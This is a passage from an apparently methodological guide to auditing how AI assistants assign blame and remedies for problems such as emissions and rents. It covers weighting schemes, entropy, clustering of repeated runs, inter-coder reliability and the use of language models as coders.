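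Aggarwal and colleagues also have a version that gives later sentences less weight, on the grounds that people are more likely to read the beginning. The weight falls to about 0.37 for the last sentence, however long the answer is. With the 1/r rule, the tenth actor gets a tenth of the weight of the first. Anthropologists use a third rule, Smith's S, when they ask people to list, for example, all the foods they can think of. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* describes it as the main statistic for such lists. The item in position *k* of a list of *L* items scores (L − k + 1)/L, so the second item in a list of ten scores 0.9, compared with 0.5 under the 1/r rule.

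These weights are all hard to justify for assistants. Aggarwal and colleagues base theirs on how often people click on search results, which may be a poor guide to how people read a paragraph. An assistant may also put its main point last ("above all, governments have failed to price carbon"). A researcher who uses a rank-weighted score should at least check whether another rule puts the assistants in the same order.

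Scoring each answer before averaging also matters, because pooling all the statements would make an answer with twenty statements count five times as much as an answer with four. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* deals with the same problem by rescaling each person's scores to add up to one, so that all 399 people count equally however many foods they listed. Equal weighting seems right for assistants too, since most users read one answer, whatever its length.

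*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research on search engines, argues that combining measures into one prominence score is defensible only if the weights correspond to an explicit objective. Weighting the first actor heavily makes sense for an auditor who wants to know what hurried readers take away, but not for one who wants to know which actors an assistant ever discusses.

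Another limitation of all the shares is that they must add up to 100 percent, although responsibility need not. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, when either bullet would have killed her. Each assassin is fully responsible. Similarly, if an assistant keeps its five statements about companies after an update and adds five about governments, companies' share falls even though the statements about them haven't changed. Reporting the average number of statements alongside the shares makes this visible. The shares may still reflect how readers assign responsibility, because people tend to hold one agent less responsible once they have identified another.

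### What entropy measures

Researchers have used entropy to describe how news coverage and public attention spread over issues. Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln(*n*) for *n* categories, gives a score from 0 (one actor gets all the statements) to 1 (all actors get equal shares), as in *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014). Assistants A and B each give one actor 50 percent of their statements, another 30 percent and the third 20 percent, so both score 0.94 even though their largest shares go to different actors. An auditor can use the score to tell whether an assistant concentrates responsibility on a few actors, but has to look at the shares to see which ones.

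Dividing by ln(n) is a problem if the codebook has many categories, because empty categories lower the score. With twelve categories instead of three, nine of them empty, the same answers would score 0.41. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda* (2018) uses a more intuitive version, the "effective number" of issues, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. It is 1 if a single issue gets all the attention and *n* if all *n* get the same amount. For A and B, it gives 2.8 effective actors, however many empty categories the codebook has.

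Researchers also need to decide whether to calculate entropy within each answer or over all the answers together. Suppose one assistant blames only governments in half its answers and only companies in the other half, while another always blames both equally. Both have two effective actors over all the answers, but within each answer the first has one and the second has two. The overall figure would not show that someone who asks the first assistant once gets a one-sided explanation.

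Researchers can also measure spread without using categories. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, had a language model extract keywords from answers about solutions to climate change, then averaged the distance in meaning between every pair. This measure can detect narrowing that a codebook's categories would miss, but it can also place different culprits close together, as it might with "landlords" and "tenants".

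### Who causes it and who should act

All of these scores treat causes and remedies separately, so they can't show whether an assistant calls on the actors it holds responsible to act. To find out, the researcher needs to cross-tabulate the two. In the example below, two more invented assistants, C and D, each gave 100 answers to a question about why emissions are high and what should be done.

| Companies' role in the answer | Assistant C | Assistant D |
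|---|---|---|
| Cause, and should act | 35 | 5 |
| Cause only | 25 | 55 |
| Should act only | 5 | 35 |
| Neither | 35 | 5 |

The rate for an actor is the share of answers naming it as a cause that also ask it to act. For example, assistants C and D each name companies as a cause in 60 answers and ask them to act in 40, so counting the two roles separately would show no difference between the assistants. But C asks companies to act in 35 of the 60 answers that name them as a cause (58 percent), while D does so in only 5 (8 percent).

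The four rows correspond to a scheme for people who need help, from *Models of helping and coping* (Brickman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 1982). In the "moral" model, people are responsible for both the problem and the solution. In the "enlightenment" model, they are responsible for only the problem and need discipline. In the "compensatory" model, they are responsible for only the solution, and in the "medical" model, they are responsible for neither. The scheme fits individuals better than companies, but "needs discipline" fairly describes a company that an assistant blames for emissions and says a government should regulate.

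Regulation is also the main reason not to read D's 8 percent as leniency towards companies. D is hardly lenient if the remedy in most of its other 55 answers is for governments to tax companies' emissions, but it might be if the remedy is for users to fly less. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can extend the table to have a row for each actor named as a cause and a column for each actor asked to act, and use the codebook's target field to see which cause each remedy would act on.

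Newspaper coverage of climate change shows why the combination matters. Liu and Huang (2023), in *Framing responsibilities for climate change in Chinese and American newspapers*, studied 438 reports from *China Daily* and 1,071 from the *New York Times*, published between 2001 and 2020. *China Daily* stressed developed countries' historical responsibility for causing climate change and urged them to do more about it. The *New York Times* stressed developing countries' current contribution to the problem and their shared responsibility for treating it. Both newspapers wrote more about treatment than about causes, so comparing those two totals would have missed the disagreement. Liu and Huang looked for recurring themes around the word "countries" rather than counting how often a single article gives one country both roles, which an auditor with coded statements can do.

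If every answer names governments, companies and individuals as causes and asks all three to act, every rate in the cross-classification is 100 percent and the table can't distinguish between answers. The researcher could then count only the main cause and main remedy in each answer, the ones that take up the largest share of its statements, or ask the assistant for a shorter answer.

### Short answers and forced choices

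Asking for an answer "in one sentence" leaves a model less room to mention everyone. Peter and colleagues used prompts such as "In a sentence, describe the best concrete solution to climate adaptation", in 64 wordings, and sampled 50 answers to each wording from each of 29 models. This let them calculate, for each wording, the share of answers that mentioned a given kind of solution. In four small, fast models from large developers, many kinds of solution appeared almost never or almost always, which shows that brevity doesn't remove saturation altogether. A single sentence can also include several remedies, as when a version of Google's Gemma 2 recommended both renewable energy and carbon capture, so asking a model to "name one" is stricter.

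However, a short answer records only the model's first choice. If model A from the first table were asked to name one culprit and always chose the actor it usually mentions first, it would answer "governments" every time. Companies would score zero despite making up half of the statements in its full answers, so a small but consistent preference for governments would look like a complete exclusion of companies. Likewise, a score of zero out of 50 in Peter and colleagues' data means that a model never gave that solution as its one-sentence answer, though it might still mention it third in a full answer.

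Forced choice goes further by supplying the list, as in "Who is most responsible for high emissions: governments, companies or individuals?" This is useful for comparing assistants with survey respondents who had the same options, but it produces a preference even where the model has none. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and added the options "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of these two 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. An auditor should offer both options and report how often the assistant takes them, separately from refusals.

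The answer format can change the position a model expresses as well as hide indifference. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models' ratings on a five-point scale differed notably from the positions in the same models' open-ended answers. Wording matters too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that small changes to the prompt had a large influence on older models' free-text and multiple-choice answers.

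Short answers are probably most useful for checking the scores of long ones. The researcher would ask the same assistant for a full answer and, in a separate conversation, for the one actor most responsible. If assistant A always opens its full answers with governments but names companies in 80 of 100 short ones, governments come first because of how A organises an explanation, and the rank-weighted share is a bad measure of its emphasis.

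### A thousand answers that are worth 64

Auditors ask each question many times because answers vary from run to run. Suppose they ask 20 questions 50 times each and find that 400 of the 1,000 answers name companies first. The usual formula for a percentage gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points, but it assumes that the answers are independent, and these are clustered by question. An assistant might nearly always name companies first when asked about plastic waste and almost never when asked about school results, so the fiftieth answer about plastic waste would add little information to the first 49.

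The within-question correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one question are. It is the variance between questions divided by the total variance. If ρ is 0, knowing the question doesn't help to predict the answer, and if it is 1, every run of a question gives the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the statistician Leslie Kish used this correlation in 1965 to correct surveys that sample people in groups. With *m* answers per question, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 answers to each of 20 questions and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 answers then carry as much information as 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64, independent ones, and the margin of error is 12 percentage points instead of 3.

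The table shows what the auditors would get from other designs with the same correlation.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |

Repeating the 20 questions can't raise the auditors' effective sample size above 20 / 0.3, or about 67 independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the general limit as 1/ρ per repeated item, where ρ is the correlation between repeated answers to the same item.

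A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four assistants with web search 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is, five times each, and recorded whether they named a particular person. The correlation within questions was 0.258. With 20 answers per question (four models, five runs), the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. On nine questions that existed in exact translation, the assistants named someone in 36.7 percent of answers in English and 15.6 percent in the local language. After correction for the correlation within questions, this large gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), because there were only nine pairs of questions.

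Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simple way to get the margin of error right, which is to average the runs of each question and treat the averages as the data. Related questions also need to be grouped. Four wordings of a question about rents form one cluster, so an audit of 20 problems in four wordings each has 80 questions but only 20 clusters. Miller's clustered standard errors account for this. On one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage, they were three times as large as the uncorrected ones. By the same reasoning, 64 wordings about climate solutions gave Peter and colleagues good evidence about climate but almost none about other problems, which is why they repeated the exercise with poverty and homelessness.

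Twenty clusters may be too few even for the corrected formulas. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the standard minimum, because the formulas tend to understate the error when there are fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals, including clustered ones, fail on small question sets.

### More questions or more runs

Auditors who want to describe how an assistant answers a certain kind of question should usually add questions rather than runs. The variance of the average is (between-question variance + within-question variance / runs per question) / questions. Adding questions shrinks both terms, including the between-question term, which more runs would leave unchanged.

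New questions cost more than new answers, though, because somebody has to write and check them. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the best number of runs per question for a fixed budget. It is the square root of the product of two ratios, within-question variance to between-question variance and the cost of a question to the cost of an answer. If ρ is 0.3, the first ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. If a question costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number is then about five. Fifty runs would be best only if a question cost about a thousand times as much. The cost of an answer includes coding it, so auditors who pay people to read every answer should run each question fewer times.

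Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical confidence interval by only 14 percent. Free-text attributions may well vary more from run to run than whether a program works. The correlation also depends on the score, since an assistant could mention companies in every answer but vary in whether it names them first. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation in a pilot with two or three runs of each question. A single run of each can't separate variation between questions from variation between runs.

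More runs are the better choice if auditors care about the particular questions they ask. These might be the 20 questions that users ask most, or a fixed set used to check whether an assistant's answers changed after an update. Differences between questions are then part of the result, not a source of error. In the example of companies named first, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for those particular 20 questions and 12 for questions in general. The published percentage is the same in both cases, so auditors have to say whether it describes those 20 questions or questions in general.

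Repeated runs also help when comparing two assistants on the same questions. If both tend to start with companies when asked about plastic waste, subtracting one's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made such paired comparisons across many benchmarks and found that the remaining noise typically came more from variation between runs than between questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing the questions and averaging over runs reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. These tests have right answers, and models tend to get the same questions wrong. Assistants may agree less about which problems are companies' fault, in which case pairing would remove less of the noise.

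A mixed model can analyze results from several assistants and many wordings together. Peter and colleagues used one that let the likelihood of a given solution coming up vary by wording and model family, and estimated the effect of post-training as an odds ratio after accounting for this variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple mixed model assumes the same amount of clustering everywhere, while Miller's formula estimates clustering directly from the data, and suggests comparing the two.

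Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If an assistant names companies first in 60 percent of answers at its normal setting, it may do so in all of them at zero. Repeated runs would then all give the same result, even though four in ten users get an answer that doesn't name companies first.

Adding more questions and runs cannot remove all of the error. If a model coder consistently miscodes answers written in one assistant's style, it will miscode the new answers too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding different coders reduces this part of the error.

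## Agreement between human coders

Suppose two people read 100 answers about rents and record whether each answer blames anybody. Both mark blame in 3 answers, both mark no blame in 93, and they disagree about 4. Their raw agreement, the share of answers that they put in the same category, is 96 percent, but they agree on only 3 of the 7 answers in which at least one of them marked blame.

Raw agreement is high here because blame is rare. A coder who marked 100 items "no blame" without reading them would still agree 95 percent of the time with a careful coder who found blame in five. Raw agreement also depends on the number of categories. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that two people choosing at random will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. A researcher therefore can't compare the percentage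 for a yes/no blame field with that for an actor field with twelve categories.

### Kappa and alpha

The usual solution is to compare what the coders did with what chance would produce:

- **Cohen's kappa** = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
- **Krippendorff's alpha** = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected agreement in kappa depends on how often each coder uses each category. Suppose each coder marked blame in 5 of 100 answers. If they had assigned those marks at random, the chance of both marking blame in a given answer would be 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance of neither doing so would be 0.95 × 0.95. The sum of these is an expected agreement of 0.905. With an observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

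*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates alpha by pooling both coders' marks. The pool contains 200 marks, 10 "blame" and 190 "no blame". Two marks drawn from it at random would differ with probability 2 × (10/200) × (190/199) = 0.0955. The coders actually differed on 4 answers in 100, so alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0955, or 0.58 again. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

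Kappa and alpha usually come out close together. If one coder had marked all four disputed answers as blame and the other none of them, alpha would stay the same and kappa would rise by 0.003. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects to kappa on principle, because a consistent difference between two coders is a form of unreliability and shouldn't raise the score. Alpha is also more practical because it works with any number of coders, with missing codes and with ordered categories. In the paper's example, five people rated whether newspaper articles presented a political challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as smaller disagreements, and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same. An auditor who grades blame as low, medium or high should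 use the ordered version of alpha.

Artstein and Poesio show that when a category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's marks that the other coder also makes. In the rent example, that share is 3 out of 5. If blame were common, with both coders marking it in 48 answers, neither marking it in 48, and the two disagreeing on 4, raw agreement would again be 96 percent, but alpha would be 0.92.

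When a category is rare, a single answer can also change alpha considerably. If the coders had agreed that one of the four disputed answers contained blame, alpha would have been 0.71. If one coder had missed blame in one of the three answers that both marked, it would have been 0.42. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice that a test sample should contain each category often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each coder marks blame in 5 percent of answers, both would mark the same answer by chance only once in 400, so following this advice would take 2,000 answers.

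It takes less work to add answers to questions like "Who is to blame for high rents?", in which blame should be common. The researcher should then report alpha separately for each wording, since it tends to be higher where blame is common. It also helps to report a confidence interval, which Hayes and Krippendorff calculate by resampling the pairs of codes thousands of times. The interval for their newspaper example ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

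### Where the thresholds come from

An alpha of 0.58 would fail most standards. Content analysts usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. The rule began, then, as a comment on one use of coded data. Krippendorff was even more tentative about 0.67, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

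Some health researchers accept a kappa of 0.61 or higher. This threshold comes from Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* compares two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis in the same patients. It labels kappas of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but calls its divisions "clearly arbitrary". If two teams had identical data and a code with a kappa of 0.7, one could accept the code under this threshold and the other reject it under a stricter one.

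Agreement that is significantly better than chance can still be too low to rely on, because even poor coders would probably do better than guessing once they had read the codebook. A study therefore also needs a threshold for acceptable agreement.

The kind of disagreement also matters. Reidsma and Carletta simulated coders who made errors and trained a small neural network on the resulting codes. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even when kappa was low. When the coders overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high. This happened even with kappa above 0.8 when the underlying pattern was weak.

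Random coding errors in an audit mostly make the difference between two assistants harder to see. But a coder who tends to read blunt sentences as accusations will find more blame in the answers of whichever assistant writes more bluntly, which could make the assistants appear to differ when they don't. At a minimum, each assistant's answers should be divided among more than one coder.

### The usual protocol

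Textbooks and published studies differ in the details, but a careful test runs roughly like this:

1. The researcher finishes the codebook and trains the coders on practice texts that won't be in the test.
2. The coders independently code a random subsample, often 10 percent of the material.
3. The researcher calculates agreement for every variable separately.
4. The coders go through their disagreements, and the researcher rewrites the rules that caused them or drops the variable.
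5. The coders test the new rules on a fresh subsample. On the old one they would agree anyway, because they have just discussed it.
6. Once the remaining variables pass, the coders divide up the rest of the material. The researcher publishes the figures from the last independent test.

Studies often use two coders in step 2, although Krippendorff recommends three or more. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff lists several practices that inflate agreement, including hiring close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, and letting coders settle doubtful cases by consensus. A subtler problem is that coders who helped write the codebook may agree because they remember conversations that were never written into the rules. Another team using the same codebook would then get different results.

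Step 3 matters because an average can hide low agreement in the field that an audit is about. If, in the statement codebook, the judgement field, which separates blame from causation alone, had an alpha of 0.4 and the other seven fields had 0.9, the average would still be 0.84.

### Agreement on responsibility in health news

Most published agreement figures for responsibility codes come from studies of health coverage. *Framing responsibility (Health Coverage)* (Reifegerste and Wiedicke, 2021) collects definitions and agreement figures from earlier studies, including Kim and Willis's study of obesity and Stefanik-Sidener's of diabetes. Two related projects on childhood obesity give figures for individual causes, *Media framing of childhood obesity* (Nimegeer, Patterson and Hilton, 2019) for British newspapers and *Media framing and construction of childhood obesity* (van Hooft, Patterson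 and colleagues, 2018) for Swedish ones. Scott's pi, which appears in the table, is nearly identical to alpha when two coders use unordered categories.

| Study | Coefficient | Causes | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Willis, US newspapers and television | Scott's pi | 0.81 personal, 0.86 societal | 0.74 personal, 0.81 societal |
| Stefanik-Sidener, *New York Times* | Alpha | 0.96 | 0.64 |
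| Nimegeer and colleagues, UK newspapers | Kappa | 0.68–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |
| van Hooft and colleagues, Swedish newspapers | Kappa | 0.6–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 |

The gap in agreement between causes and solutions in the diabetes study may come from overlap between its solution categories. The study classed improving one's diet as a personal solution and controlling blood sugar as a medical one, but people with diabetes often control their blood sugar by changing what they eat. Coders of assistants' answers could have the same problem with overlapping remedies, such as "build public housing" and "increase supply".

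The ranges for the two newspaper projects leave out the codes that failed. Nimegeer and colleagues required a kappa of 0.61 and dropped three causes that missed it: dieting, the normalisation of obesity, and technological developments. The last two are societal causes, and dropping them left only three in the study. This may have affected the main result, which was that 59.8 percent of articles mentioned an individual cause and 28.3 percent a societal one. The Swedish coders kept both codes and found normalisation in 5.9 percent of articles and technology in 10.6 percent. If the British newspapers had mentioned them equally often, and always in articles with no other societal cause, the societal figure would have risen to about 45 percent, still below the individual figure but with about half the gap.

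These two codes failed in Britain, but in Sweden normalisation had a kappa of 0.9 and technology 0.7. The opposite happened with a code for whether an article called obesity an economic burden on society, which scored 0.63 in Britain and failed in Sweden. The Swedish team had discussed ambiguous articles and written the resulting definitions into a guide before the second coder started, which probably helped. Chance may also have contributed, because the second coder read 70 articles, and at a rate of 5.9 percent only about four of them would have mentioned normalisation.

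Some published figures don't measure agreement. Zhang and Jin's study of depression coverage, which Reifegerste and Wiedicke also include, reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.91. Two coders' counts can correlate perfectly even if the coders never agree, for example when one always records exactly one more cause than the other.

All of these coders judged whole articles or broadcasts, which is easier than finding and classifying every attribution statement. The figures also don't cover episodic and thematic codes, so an auditor who wanted to use those would have to test agreement on them from scratch. Episodic answers would be rare, as blame is, so a few disagreements would lower alpha sharply. If two coders agree that 2 answers out of 100 are episodic and 96 are thematic, but disagree on the other 2, alpha is 0.66.

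### Testing coders on assistants' answers

It is worth hiding which assistant wrote each answer, because a coder who has heard that one company's model is preachy may find more blame in its answers. This is easy to do in an audit, whereas newspaper coders can usually see which paper they are reading. Removing the assistant's name isn't always enough, since assistants also differ in their headings, lists and the phrases they repeat. To check, the researcher can ask the coders to guess which assistant wrote each answer. If their guesses are mostly right, it would be sensible to convert all the answers to plain paragraphs and test again.

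The test sample should include every assistant and as many questions as possible. Hayes and Krippendorff require that the items in a test be independent. Repeated answers to one question are not, so it is better to take one answer per question from each assistant.

When the unit of coding is the statement, coders have to agree on where the statements are before they can agree on what they contain. Checking whether their boundaries match exactly is a poor test of this. Artstein and Poesio describe two coders who divide a text of 50 utterances into two parts and place the boundary one utterance apart. This looks like good agreement, but the coefficient is only 0.65. For an audit, it should be enough that both coders found an attribution involving the same actor or condition in the same sentence.

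The researcher should report agreement on finding statements separately from agreement on classifying them, because a high alpha for categories can hide missed statements. Suppose one coder finds ten statements in an answer and the other finds only six of them. If they classify those six identically, alpha for the categories is 1, even though the second coder missed four. The missed statements may well be of one kind, such as causes that name no agent ("supply has not kept up"), which are easy to overlook. Before classifying, both coders should receive the same agreed list of statements.

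A codebook that worked for earlier models may not work for a new one. Coders trained on answers that list one cause per bullet point may struggle with a model that links causes in long sentences ("because councils restrict building, investors see homes as a safe bet, which lets landlords raise rents"). Whenever an audit adds a model, the coders should independently code some of its answers, and the researcher should calculate alpha for that model alone. If alpha is much lower than for the other models, the new model's scores aren't yet comparable with theirs.

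### Slips and double meanings

Coders may disagree because one of them skipped a line, because the codebook doesn't cover the case, or because the text supports two readings. For example, an assistant might write that "governments have been slow to act on rents". One coder takes this as a description of how long action took, while the other takes it as blame because it implies that governments neglected a duty to act sooner. Both have read the sentence carefully, and an ordinary user could read it either way.

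Having coders label the same items twice helps to separate errors from real differences in interpretation. *Consistency is Key* (2023) examines how often researchers in language processing do this. If a coder marks "slow to act" as blame in March but not in April, the original disagreement with another coder may have come from a slip or from real doubt. If both coders repeat their original codes a month later, they probably hold different but stable interpretations. Researchers can also ask coders to write down a reason for each judgement of blame. A coder who reads the other's reason and says "I missed that" made an error, while one who says "I see why you'd think so" has probably found an ambiguity.

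Many teams settle disagreements by adjudication, in which a third person or a discussion produces one final code. This corrects the data when a coder has made a slip. When a sentence is ambiguous, though, adjudication replaces two defensible readings with one, and later users of the data can't tell that there were two. Suppose one assistant writes ten sentences that plainly accuse governments of neglect, and another writes ten ambiguous ones, such as that governments were "slow to act". If the adjudicator codes the ambiguous sentences as blame, both assistants score ten, even though the second assistant's users may come away with quite different impressions from each other.

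Researchers can remedy this by keeping the original codes alongside the final ones and reporting a range. In the example at the start of this section, 3 percent of answers contain blame if both coders have to see it, and 7 percent if one is enough. If another assistant's range is 12 to 15 percent, it blames more often by either count. If its range is 5 to 9 percent, the comparison depends on how the researcher treats ambiguous sentences, and readers of the audit should know that. Adjudicated codes are still useful for the main analysis, but researchers can't calculate alpha from them because the coders have already resolved their disagreements.

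### Whether to balance coders' politics

"Landlords charge what the market will bear" might sound like an accusation to a coder who distrusts landlords and like textbook economics to one who doesn't. If all the coders lean the same way, they may agree closely on a reading that half the population would reject. Krippendorff wants coders to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results. In an audit of political topics, those people surely include people of different parties.

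Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor who consults two analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but when they do agree about a stock, the investor has better reason to trust them. Similarly, a politically mixed group of coders may have a lower alpha than a uniform one, but each instance of blame they agree on will be more convincing. Replacing the dissenters to raise alpha would therefore be a mistake.

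One coder from each political side isn't enough, because any difference between them could come from personal habits instead of politics. With three from each side, the researcher can compare alpha within the two groups and between them. If alpha is about the same in all these comparisons, politics is probably not affecting the codes. If agreement is lower between the groups than within them, and only in the judgement field, the researcher should look at the disputed sentences and see whether a clearer rule would help. Political balance hardly matters for fields such as the actor's name. It also doesn't guarantee other kinds of variety, since a group split evenly between the parties could still consist entirely of students who rent.

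### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Coders can agree closely on a rule that leaves out most of what the researcher wants to know. In *Conversations and Medical News Frames on Twitter* (2020), Park, Park and Chong sorted 40 popular news items about COVID-19 in South Korea by their dominant frame, and the coders reached a kappa of 0.837. But an item counted as "attribution of responsibility" only if it suggested that government agencies, politicians or officials were responsible. Much of the public discussion at the time was about a religious group whose members had spread the virus in Daegu. A story that held the group responsible would have had to go into another category, such as morality or conflict. The definition may have suited the study, but an auditor who used it would not record when assistants held companies or individuals responsible.

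The kappa of 0.837 is based on only the eight items that the second coder read. With so few items, that value means the two coders disagreed on exactly one. A second disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.67.

Researchers can also arrive at a bad rule by trying to improve agreement. *Taming our wild data* (van Enschot et al., 2024) discusses the tension between reliability and validity in coding texts. Suppose coders keep disagreeing about blame, and the researcher decides that a statement counts as blame only if it contains "fault", "fail" or "greed". Alpha will rise to nearly 1, but the coders will make the same mistakes as a program that counts words. It is usually better to split the judgement into smaller steps, as the paper recommends. The coders could first record whether the answer mentions a duty, and then whether it says that the actor neglected it.

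To check that a rule still measures blame, the researcher can give a few dozen answers to people who have never seen the codebook and ask them whom, if anyone, each answer blames. The codebook needs another revision if most of these readers see blame in a third of the answers that the coders marked as containing no blame, even if the coders have an alpha of 0.95.

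## Language models as coders

An audit that puts 200 questions to ten assistants, five times each, produces 10,000 answers. At three minutes an answer, one person would need 500 hours to code them, and would have to start again if the researcher changed a rule in the codebook. A language model that applies the codebook, called a model coder, can code the same answers in an afternoon and recode them the next day under the new rule. Bruinsma and colleagues used a single model to score all 148,302 of their texts.

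### Setting up a model coder

The researcher writes a prompt containing the codebook, followed by a few examples coded by people and the text to be coded. The prompt also specifies the format of the reply, such as one row per attribution statement. Requiring each row to include the exact words it is based on helps, because a simple program can then check that those words appear in the text being coded.

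Ahmed (2026), in *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, set up a language model to code 403 headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Ahmed tested the codebook on 20 headlines and then froze it. The prompt included five examples that covered all the categories. Ahmed used a dated version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to guard against unannounced updates. Software rejected any reply in the wrong format and repeated the request, which happened with only 3 of the first 324 headlines.

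Ahmed also set the temperature to zero, which suits a coder but not the assistant under audit. This setting doesn't prevent errors, since a coder that misreads a sentence will probably misread it the same way every time.

To find out how often that happens, people have to code a random sample of the same answers. The researcher can use part of this sample to improve the prompt but should keep the rest for a single final test, since a prompt adjusted to fit 100 answers may do worse on the next 100. As with human coders, the researcher should calculate agreement separately for each field of the codebook and each assistant.

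### Agreement on news frames

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested several models on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers drew up a codebook of seven frames and marked which frames appeared in each of 100 articles. They then discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the models, received instructions but no coded examples. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two researchers in each round, and between Claude's codes and one researcher's final codes.

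| Frame | People, first round | People, second round | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Global relations | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Broader health issues | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
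| Average | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Claude did slightly better than the two people did before their discussion, and much worse than they did after it. The second-round scores probably overstate the people's performance, because they seem to have recoded articles they had just discussed. The frame closest to an attribution of responsibility is public health failure, which covers bureaucratic obstacles and incompetence in handling the outbreak. On that frame, Claude's score of 0.68 would just pass the usual threshold for tentative conclusions.

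Some codebook fields don't need a language model. When the task was only to decide whether an article was really about mpox, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.90 and Claude scored 0.88.

An older test shows how poorly a single-label scheme can capture attributions of responsibility. Alonso del Barrio, Tiel and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *Human Interest or Conflict?*, had GPT-3.5 choose one of Semetko and Valkenburg's five frames for each of 2,000 items from Dutch television news. A human coder had put 475 items under attribution of responsibility. The model recognised practically none of them and put about two thirds under conflict. A current model would surely do better, but part of the problem is the scheme. The human coder typically chose responsibility when one party accused another of causing a problem, which is also a conflict. Because there was only one coder, we don't know how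 many other people would have made the same choice.

*Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to assign each text one of 14 frames. The model was prompted to summarise the text, name at least two possible frames, compare them and then choose. On 700 texts, 50 for each frame, it matched the original human label 36 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without these steps. Guessing would give 7 percent, so 36 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31.

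That is low, but people who read some of the same texts usually disagreed with the labels too. Ten annotators each chose one frame for each of ten texts, and only 32 of their 100 choices matched the original label. They also disagreed with each other, choosing between three and six different frames for each text. The researchers selected the ten texts deliberately, so these results can't be used to estimate agreement across the whole collection, but they suggest that a single "correct" frame is a poor standard for judging any coder.

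### Checking labels is not coding

After choosing a frame, the annotators read the model's explanation of its choice and rated how much sense it made. The ratings for the ten texts average 3.9 out of 5, although Alonso del Barrio and colleagues report 4.1. In the 64 cases where an annotator had chosen a different frame from the model, willingness to switch to the model's frame averaged about 2.9 out of 5. So a fluent explanation can make people doubt a choice they have just made. People who code a test set should therefore finish before they see any of the model's output.

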